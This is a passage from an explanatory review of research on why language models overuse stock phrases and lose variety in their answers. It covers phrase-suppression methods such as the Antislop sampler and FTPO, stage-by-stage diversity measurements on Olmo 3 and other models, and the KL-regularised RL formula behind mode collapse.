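It remains unclear whether preference optimisation in particular causes stock phrases. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 21 words that became more common in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training was the cause, but an exploratory experiment with human raters did not establish the mechanism. One possible mechanism is typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text.

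### Is the style any narrower than one author's?

A recognisable style may not be a fault. Human authors have favourite words too, and a model's style may be no narrower than one person's. Readers would tire of any novelist who wrote half of everything they read, and the model's style may grate only because everyone is reading text from the same model.

This is a fair criticism of overuse ratios, which compare one model with a large group of people. A crime writer who wrote a long series about one detective would also have a very high ratio for the detective's name. A better test would compare a model with individual people who had each written hundreds of pieces from the same prompts, but none of the studies described here did that.

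The linguist Karolina Rudnicka noticed the same mismatch while comparing essays by ChatGPT with essays by many different people. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, she applied Burrows's Delta, a standard test of authorship based on the frequencies of common words, to short texts about diabetes. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's full set and 1.49 from Gemini's. A random tenth of Gemini's texts had a distance of 0.84 from Gemini's full set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Each sample was part of the set it matched, which makes the match look closer than it is, but the two chatbots seem to write like two different authors. The test doesn't show whether either chatbot's style is narrower than a person's.

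*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) did compare models with individuals, using the grammatical constructions in articles by 12 New York Times writers. The journalists differed from one another more than a journalist differed from a model, which suggests that the models' grammar is close to an average of human grammar. The models differed very little from one another. The objection looks strong, at least for grammar, because the models write like an ordinary author, and readers who switch to another company's chatbot get nearly the same grammar.

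But a capable human author can also change style when the job requires it, and models do this less well. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT adjusted its style to the type of text but varied less between types than human writing did. Unless the same people wrote all the types, this again compares one author with many. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested this more directly by having six models write reviews in the style of particular people. Each model's imitations still formed a recognisable cluster, and some models covered a narrower range than others. The study compared these imitations with the original writers' work but not with imitations by other people, which might also carry traces of whoever wrote them.

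Overexposure is only one reason the style grates. *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about taste and AI fiction, argues that "It's not X, it's Y" is a good technique in moderation, but that training encourages it because it pleases inexperienced raters. It becomes irritating when it appears every few sentences, which even someone reading their first chatbot story could notice.

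The objection's point that everyone is reading the same author is more a reason for concern than a defence. People also use chatbots to edit their own writing. In experiments for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), models polished or rephrased texts by many people, which preserved the meaning but reduced the differences in style between the writers. Wu and colleagues report that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% in similar experiments. A reader who avoids chatbots may therefore still encounter the chatbots' style in other people's prose.

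## How can stock phrases be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can suppress almost any phrase they can list, though the drawbacks depend on the method. Adding an instruction to the prompt is easy but unreliable. Software that checks the text as the model writes it can catch every banned phrase, but a very long list makes generation about 25 times slower. Retraining avoids this delay but may make the writing worse. With any of these methods, the model may also start overusing a different phrase.

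### Asking the model to stop

A one-line instruction in the prompt sometimes works well. For *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 Italian speeches, essays and promotional texts. Half of the prompts included a line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid "not X but Y" and its variants. With that line, the construction was 72% rarer in speeches and 70% rarer in essays. It was also 48% rarer in promotional texts, but that difference could be due to chance. The two larger models stopped using it entirely, while the smallest used it about half as often.

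When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave 20 models a general instruction to avoid clichéd character names, two characters picked at random shared a name slightly more often than before, though the average increase was not statistically significant. Giving each model a list of the 20 names it used most and forbidding them worked much better.

Instructions can also backfire. A prompt that forbids a phrase has to contain it, which may make the model more likely to use it. Paech and colleagues call this the pink elephant problem. This problem can't explain the failure of the vague instruction, which mentioned no names. A prohibition can also draw attention to a whole topic. Llama 3.3 70B normally gave characters proper names in 12% of its stories. With the list of forbidden names in its prompt, it named them far more often, and in about 200 stories it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times.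 Its collision rate, the chance that two characters share a name, rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

### Blocking a phrase as the model writes it

Token banning sets the probability of chosen tokens to almost zero, so the model never picks them. But most phrases, and many words, are longer than one token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a developer can block the word only by blocking "cat", which also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Paech and colleagues tested token banning on Gemma-3-12b and found that banning 8,000 patterns reduced writing quality, as graded by GPT-5, from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. They considered the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

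Their alternative, the Antislop sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model generates text as usual, and the software stores the probabilities of the candidate tokens at each position.
2. The software scans the new text for banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
3. When it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the phrase and discards everything from there on.
4. It lowers that token's probability and picks again from the plausible candidates.

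The word "cat" remains available, because the software only steps in when "atonic" follows.

A setting called ban strength, s, controls how far the probability falls in step 4:

p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s)

Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, and the sampler in this example excludes candidates less than 10% as likely as the leader, so it picks "Tapestry" again. At a strength of 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and "Mural" would be about five times as likely.

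At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, and GPT-5 rated the stories slightly higher than the originals. But a strength of 0.4 gave the best balance in the tests, suppressing about 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary stories while still allowing a banned phrase when the prompt required it. The sampler can also match sentence patterns, and it eliminated "not X, but Y" from the output of the small model Qwen3-4B.

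The main drawback is slower generation. Banning 1,000 patterns cut output speed by 69% and banning 8,000 cut it by 96%, so the same hardware would take about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively, to produce the same amount of text. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since most users need much shorter lists. The version they timed also wastes work because it checks each chunk of text only after generating the whole chunk.

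The sampler needs access to the model's token probabilities, which most users of commercial models don't have. They can still filter or rewrite finished text. Boggia generated six versions of each text and kept the one with the fewest "not X but Y" constructions, which reduced them from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Having a model rewrite each draft removed them completely. Both methods require generating extra text. The test used only two prompts per genre.

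### Training the phrase out

Final Token Preference Optimisation (FTPO), also from Paech and colleagues, trains the ban into the model's weights, so generation runs at full speed. Its training examples come from the sampler's corrections. Each example consists of an unfinished text that stops just before a banned phrase would begin, one rejected next token and several accepted ones. For the text "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the accepted ones include "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

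FTPO adjusts logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each accepted token c, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and let m be the margin by which it should win. The main part of the loss is a weighted average over the accepted tokens:

L(preference) = Σ w × ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)) / Σ w

The weight w is 1 when an accepted token scores no higher than the rejected one, 0.5 when it leads by half the margin, and 0 once it leads by the full margin, so training then stops increasing that token's lead.

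Two more terms keep the model close to its original state. One lets the logits of the accepted and rejected tokens move freely within a small window, but holds them near their old values beyond it. The other penalises any change to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, so demoting "Elara" should have little effect on unrelated words.

Writing quality depends heavily on these safeguards. With the margin effectively disabled, quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Removing the hold on the accepted and rejected tokens reduced quality to 39.7. Making that hold eight times as strong preserved quality but reduced suppression from 85% to 56%.

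Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same examples, except that DPO could use only one accepted token at a time. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge. The results for Gemma-3-12b were:

| Training | Banned patterns | Suppression | Writing quality | Vocabulary variety | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
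| None | none | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

FTPO kept writing quality close to the original model's, while DPO lost 5 to 13 points. The gap was larger in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where the original model scored 51.3, the FTPO models 47.5 to 52.3 and the DPO models 26.9 to 36.6. FTPO lowered the MMLU score by three points with the shortest list but, oddly, not with the longest. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO led DPO in suppression by only two points.

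DPO's poor writing scores also depend on its settings. The models in the table used a β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, a β of 1.0 kept the model closer to the reference. Quality fell by less than 1%, but suppression reached only 75%, compared with 94% for FTPO.

FTPO did less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which easily became repetitive during training. Paech and colleagues had to restrict training to the model's output layer, and suppression was 66%. All the writing scores came from AI judges, so nobody yet knows whether human readers would notice the same differences.

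### Does another phrase take its place?

A suppression rate covers only the phrases on the banned list, so it doesn't show whether the model has started to overuse others. Paech and colleagues expected new ones to emerge, and their software can repeat the whole process to catch them. There is some evidence that the problem is limited, because the FTPO-trained Gemma's slop fingerprint was closer to those of human authors than any other model's was.

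Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested displacement with character names. They split the collision rate between names that were already common in a model's ordinary stories and all other names. Forbidding each model's 20 favourite names reduced the part from common names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but raised the part from other names from 0.2% to 1.4%. Gemma 3 27B replaced "Tiber" with "Hemlock", and Qwen 3.6 35B replaced "Elara" with "Zog".

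They call this the balloon effect and write that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones, but their averages show a milder effect. The total collision rate fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, and the most common name's share of all characters fell from 21% to 8%, so new names brought back only about a fifth of the repetition that the ban had removed.

More seriously, the ban made the names less plausible. The share of names that appear in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German stories.

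The same study included an FTPO-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, a rare outside test of that method. The collision rate fell from 9.1% to 4.4%, but "Tiber" was still the most common name, with 47 uses, down from 68. These reductions are much smaller than the 90% suppression, although this test used a larger model and different prompts, and counted all names rather than only banned ones.

A running count can catch new favourites that a fixed list would miss. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used one in a method called speculative naming. They had the model write a story with placeholders for the characters' names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each set. Software chose the most probable set in which every name accounted for less than 2% of characters, both in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run. If no set qualified, it chose the one with the least overused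 names.

The collision rate fell by 95%, to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were in the register. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Without the count, the placeholders and the five proposals still reduced collisions by 89%, but "Elara" remained the top name throughout one model's run of 209 stories.

Some of that improvement depends on how the study counted names. It treated "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different, and counting by first name alone raises the collision rate to 1.0%. Three readers also compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. By majority vote, they found the names from speculative naming more natural than the ordinary ones in six of the eight pairs that had a clear winner, but eight pairs are too few to be conclusive.

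Nobody has shown that stock phrases behave like names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer", but they leave the experiment to future work. Replacing a phrase is also harder than replacing a name, because the rest of the sentence may have to change.

### Constructions that are sometimes useful

Changing "Elara" to "Nadia" does little harm to a story, but removing "not X but Y" takes away an ordinary way to correct a mistake. If a user has said that a faster processor didn't help, it is useful to reply that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. If nobody has mentioned the processor, there is no mistake to correct, and the reply can just say that the disk is the bottleneck.

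*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent in answers from five commercial models, which used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Of 307 uses by the models, about 46% made a correction that the context called for, 53% were accurate but unnecessary, and 1% were faulty. Of 33 human uses, 64% were called for. The exact shares are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 5.5 supplied the labels, which the researchers then audited. Still, a complete ban would remove many useful sentences along with the needless ones.

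Training a model to avoid a stock phrase might not remove the habit behind it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that "rather than" was seven times as frequent in language-processing papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. They suspect that training models to avoid this phrase would make them express the same contrast in other words. They have not tested this, but they found that human raters and reward models favour the phrase, so the pressure that produced it would remain.

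Peng and colleagues found similar pressure in Mandarin. When the contrast was unnecessary, three of five reward models still scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons that were not ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as judges, also favoured the construction, and no more strongly where the context called for it. An AI judge with this bias would be unreliable for deciding which uses to remove. Developers can also try to remove the source of the pressure, as OpenAI did when it removed the goblin reward.

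Training can suppress the construction without changing the original reward. Boggia trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. DPO on 570 pairs of responses increased the construction from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words, while SFT on 797 plainly worded responses reduced it from 75.4 to 1.7. The two attempts used different amounts of data, so they don't show that SFT is generally the better method.

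Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre, not zero. They can do this by scaling the adapter's effect. In essays, the rate fell from 51.3 with the adapter off to 12.3 at three-quarters strength, close to a human reference rate of about 12, and to zero at full strength. In speeches, it reached zero at half strength. In promotional texts, it rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength, then fell. With only two prompts per genre, some of this unevenness may be noise.

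The human rates used as a target are also doubtful. In a hand-labelled Italian sample, Boggia's detector was right about 82% of the constructions it flagged in AI text, but only 17% of those in human text. If the human reference rates include as many false alarms, they are far too high. Even at the right rate, a model could keep the needless contrasts and lose the helpful ones. The experiment measured only how often the construction appeared, so it doesn't show whether the adapter changed the meaning of the text.

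### Rewarding uncertainty during pretraining

Mahapatra tried the deepest remedy, which is to change how a base model learns in the first place. Besides correct predictions, the modified pretraining rewards entropy, H, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread:

loss = prediction loss − λH

The reasoning is that a model with less concentrated predictions should be less likely to repeat the same phrases. But a large λ also rewards the model for being less certain than it should be. Suppose only two tokens can come next, and the correct probabilities are 90% and 10%. The loss is lowest when the model gives the more likely token a probability of about 88% at λ = 0.1, 71% at λ = 1 and 57% at λ = 5, which is close to even odds.

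Mahapatra trained four models with 410 million parameters from scratch. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 48 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 48 tokens. An overuse ratio of 1 matches the human-written baseline.

| λ | Average overuse ratio | Perplexity | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
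| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra calls λ = 5 the best setting because it combines a ratio fairly close to 1 with the most varied wording. But its perplexity is 16 times that of the ordinary model, which means it typically gives the correct next token one-sixteenth the probability. Mahapatra attributes the increase to greater diversity and says that perplexity is separate from text quality. The experiment included no human ratings or other test of whether the text made sense, and varied wording doesn't show that it did, since incoherent text can also look diverse.

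The average ratio of 0.78 doesn't show that the style became human either, because overused and missing features partly cancel out. The λ = 5 model still used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the baseline, "landscape" 3.4 times and numbered lists 3.2 times. Ten of the tracked features, including parentheses and ellipses, never appeared in its output. The penalty reduced the use of "landscape", which the ordinary model used 19 times as often as the baseline, but "robust" and numbered lists became more common.

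The comparison with commercial models is also misleading, because the small model had almost all of its advantage without the penalty. Mahapatra reports that the λ = 5 model's average was 97% to 98% closer to the human baseline than the averages of three commercial models. By the same calculation, the small model with no penalty was already 95% to 97% closer.

Setting λ to 5 seems to have badly damaged the model's ability to predict text without fixing its stylistic faults. A λ of 0.1 looks more promising, since it brought the average ratio closest to 1 and raised perplexity by only 11%. But that result comes from a single small base model, and nobody has checked whether the benefit would remain after fine-tuning the model into an assistant.

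## At which stage of training are alternatives lost?

In most models measured stage by stage, the largest loss of alternatives occurs during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference optimisation usually removes further alternatives, but how many depends on how varied the model's outputs still are by then. Early commentators blamed RLHF almost entirely, partly because they were mistaken about how OpenAI had trained one model.

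### The model that kept choosing 97

In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared two OpenAI models by asking each for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The fine-tuned text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the wording of the request changed, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between 10% and 70%. Janus, who wrote the post, attributed this to RLHF, including in the original title.

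Janus also checked whether text-davinci-002 was acting like a base model at a low temperature. The model answered "Are bugs real?" almost every time by explaining that there was no one answer. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before it moved away from the stock reply. Training had made that reply so likely that any temperature high enough to produce other sensible answers also produced gibberish.

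Several people then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and Janus added a correction to the post. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT, so the narrowing in the best-known example attributed to RLHF came from SFT.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, the base model's numbers were not consistently more spread out than those of the fine-tuned models. But two of the four prompts were unlikely to show mode collapse, because they imitated a Python session or a command line, and Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even numbers when it imitated Python.

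A commenter also objected to the reply's measure, which was how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. A model can have many options at every step and still end every story at a wedding party. The commenter suggested using embeddings to compare whole answers, as most later studies did. The reply's author had already tried this and given up because the embeddings available at the time placed similar answers far apart.

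Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write from different perspectives. This fits users' reports, but commercial versions can differ in data and methods as well as training stages. To find the stage responsible, researchers need to compare copies of one model saved before and after each stage.

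### From SFT to RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4 also rated the RLHF summaries higher, even for news articles unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

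When Kirk and colleagues compared single summaries of different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were again less varied, though the gap was much smaller. They also sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model for each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On the wording and embedding measures, these summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's scoring preferences therefore can't fully explain the drop, and something about training against it must contribute.

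The reply to Janus suggested that the KL penalty should protect variety because it keeps the model close to its starting point. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, variety among answers to the same prompt fell further. The theory behind the penalty, covered in the next section, helps explain this.

For general instruction following, their initial tests found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because the measures suit short texts, and the longer answers that RLHF models tend to give can distort them. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so its range of answers may already have been narrow.

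In both tasks the comparison started from the SFT model, so it shows that RLHF can remove variety that remains after SFT, but it doesn't show how much SFT had already removed.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured the spread of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs separately at each step of a controlled pipeline. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A model that is equally likely to begin a story with "The keeper" or "A keeper" is uncertain about its next token, but it may write the same plot every time. This distinction is close to the commenter's objection, and two studies can disagree about which stage reduces variety because they measure different kinds of it.

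### Three training lines from one base model

The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute released a checkpoint, or saved copy, of the model after every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version, consisting of the base model and 12 models trained from it along three paths.

- The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data contained about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning (RL) followed.
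- The Instruct line went through the same stages but answers directly. Its SFT data contained about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and its DPO data about 260,000 pairs.
- The RL-Zero line consists of six models that went straight from the base model to RL, with no SFT or DPO.

Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, contested opinions, mathematics and programming. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model gave 16 answers per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning and calculated the mean embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

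| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's losses occurred at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its SFT data, which came from only two teachers and so covered a small part of the possible answers. The Instruct line's losses were spread more evenly across the training stages, and it ended up with a slightly narrower range of answers than the Think line.

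The SFT figure for the Instruct line is easy to misread because that line started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Variety fell from 100% in the base model to 38% after the Think model's SFT, rose to 62% after a second round of SFT on broader data, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RL. Skobelev and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the population it should represent.

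The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For stories, SFT caused losses of 56% in Think and 49% in Instruct, while DPO caused losses of only 6% and 9%. Conversations about contested topics followed the same pattern. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more variety than SFT on only six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries, algebra and geometry. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, DPO increased the Instruct model's variety by 21 points and RL then removed 37. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers narrowed the model to one way of solving each problem.

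The RL-Zero models stayed varied partly because they learned less, so their 93% is weaker evidence for skipping SFT and DPO than it seems. They got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge gave their stories about the same rating as the base model's.

One RL-Zero model is a partial exception. After longer training on code, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%, with no loss of overall variety. But its correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

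Most of the RL-Zero models also trained on rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, where software can check the answers. Their results therefore don't rule out a loss of alternatives during RLHF, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

### What kind of variety disappears?

In the Think line's stories, measured diversity of wording rose over training while diversity of meaning fell. The score on a length-corrected version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model. Over the same stages, the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories among the 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Repetition within individual stories also lowers the distinct-n score, which may partly explain the base model's low result.

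Written reasoning might also make answers more uniform, because it largely settles the answer before the model gives it. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer straight away. The final model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but on most tasks its answers were about as uniform as before. For stories, the mean distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's.

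Removing the reasoning restored some variety in summaries, although the paper states that it never did. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially on both sets of news summaries. The summaries became much worse, though. The AI judge preferred the Reddit ones to the human-written references only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so the extra variety probably came in part from mistakes. Outside summarisation, the results support the paper's conclusion that the narrowing is stored in the model's weights.

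Mistakes matter for the base model too. Its wrong answers add to its variety, and nobody wants those back. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice, once among all answers and once among correct answers only. The share of the drop that is real narrowing is

real share = (drop among correct answers) / (drop among all answers)

On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the base model scored 0.291 for all answers and 0.196 for correct ones. The final Think model scored 0.089 and 0.064:

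(0.196 − 0.064) / (0.291 − 0.089) = 0.132 / 0.202 = 65%

The paper's text gives a much lower figure for MBPP, 38%. It gives 83% for IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable conditions such as a minimum length, and less than 10% for HumanEval. The published scores of the two final models imply 62% to 65% for MBPP and 91% to 95% for IFEval. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but in both sets of figures a larger share of the loss is real on IFEval than on MBPP.

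One weakness of the method is that the base model may have been scored on easier prompts than the models it is compared with, because a prompt counts towards a model's correct-only score only if that model got it right at least twice in 16 attempts.

Real narrowing is a practical drawback even when there is only one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent answer. Doing this with 16 samples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

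It is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy, because a model that is right 93% of the time has little room to improve. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### What the Olmo 3 comparison can't separate

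Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, rather than the method alone, shapes when variety disappears. That is plausible, but their design can't isolate the effect of data. The two SFT datasets differ in the number of teachers and in whether they include reasoning and function-calling examples, and the DPO datasets differ too. The Instruct line also started from an already narrowed model, so its recovery might come from the broader data or from retraining a narrow model on something new. A clean test would train the same base model on each dataset and keep everything else fixed.

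*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on AI-written text from diverse sources can reduce the narrowing. This gives some separate support to the idea that two teachers were too few, though it doesn't show how much of the Think line's 62% loss was due to them.

The order of the stages also makes the methods hard to compare. SFT came first in both full lines, when there was the most variety to lose. DPO removed only 4% in the Think line, but by then just 38% was left. No model in the study went straight from the base model to DPO, so the table describes two recipes and can't be used to rank the methods by how much they narrow a model. A recipe that put DPO first might well show the largest drop at the DPO stage.

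### Do other models lose variety at the same stage?

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the previous generation, OLMo 2 7B, with a measure that doesn't use embeddings. They showed a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt, one after another, and recorded how well it could predict the last one. If the answers are alike, the last one is easier to predict from the earlier ones. Gibberish would also be hard to predict, so they multiplied the result by a score for how plausible each answer was on its own.

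| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (150) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about 76% of the total drop on the general instructions and 63% on the NoveltyBench prompts, which allow many answers. RL accounts for 5% or less on both. Khoriaty and colleagues describe the drop at DPO as statistically significant on both sets, but their results table lists a p-value of 1.0 for the general instructions. This is probably an error, because a drop this large and consistent over 150 prompts could hardly be due to chance.

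The comparison with the base model is less controlled than the others because the base model received each prompt as plain text, while the fine-tuned models received it in their usual chat format. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that chat formats themselves reduce variety, so some of the apparent effect of SFT could come from the format.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested random number choice in Llama 3.1 and versions of it from successive stages of the open Tulu 3 training recipe. They asked each model for a number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the fine-tuned versions favoured 7. The base model's answers were closest to an even spread, followed by the SFT version's. The base model's most common answer was also 7, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference. Janus, by contrast, had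 found that text-davinci-002's favourite numbers were mostly unrelated to davinci's.

The models also played hide and seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A player who hid completely at random would score about 71.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
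|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full recipe, including RL | −55.2 | −33.6 |

SFT again caused the largest drop, 52 points in the smaller model and 45 in the larger one. DPO lowered the scores by another 32 and 36 points, respectively. The final RL stage made little difference.

Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that during SFT, a model's first answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of several answers was right fell rapidly because the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each question. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline.

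Some evidence points away from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of story writing in which diversity fell most steeply at DPO, and another study that found SFT had little effect on diversity. Differences in SFT data could explain both results, because an SFT dataset that preserves more of a model's diversity leaves more for DPO to remove.

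## Why does preference training narrow a model's answers, and does longer training make it worse?

Preference training narrows a model's answers because the model that would score best in training gives only a narrow range of answers. At common settings, a small difference in reward between two answers becomes a very large difference in how often the model gives them. Raters' preference for familiar text adds to the effect. Longer training usually narrows the answers further because it brings the model closer to that best-scoring model. It can also make the model harder to steer and its answers worse.

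### The target of preference training

In RLHF, let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, π(y) the model's probability of giving that answer, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. Training searches for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. Because r(y) equals β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the two sums combine into one:

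−β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

Now divide every π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1 as probabilities do, and call the results π*(y). The expression becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is π* itself:

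π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this already well-known formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out whether a perfectly trained model would give varied answers. The formula also applies to DPO. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's loss comes from rearranging it, which removes the need for a reward model.

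The formula is easiest to read as a comparison between two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. When β is small, even a small gap can produce a large factor. For a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the factor is more than 10⁴³.

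### How a small majority takes over

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model gives the two equally often. Reward models usually assume that exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals the odds of a person preferring A, a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. Here those odds are 60/40, or 1.5, so the trained model's odds of giving A are

1.5^(1/β)

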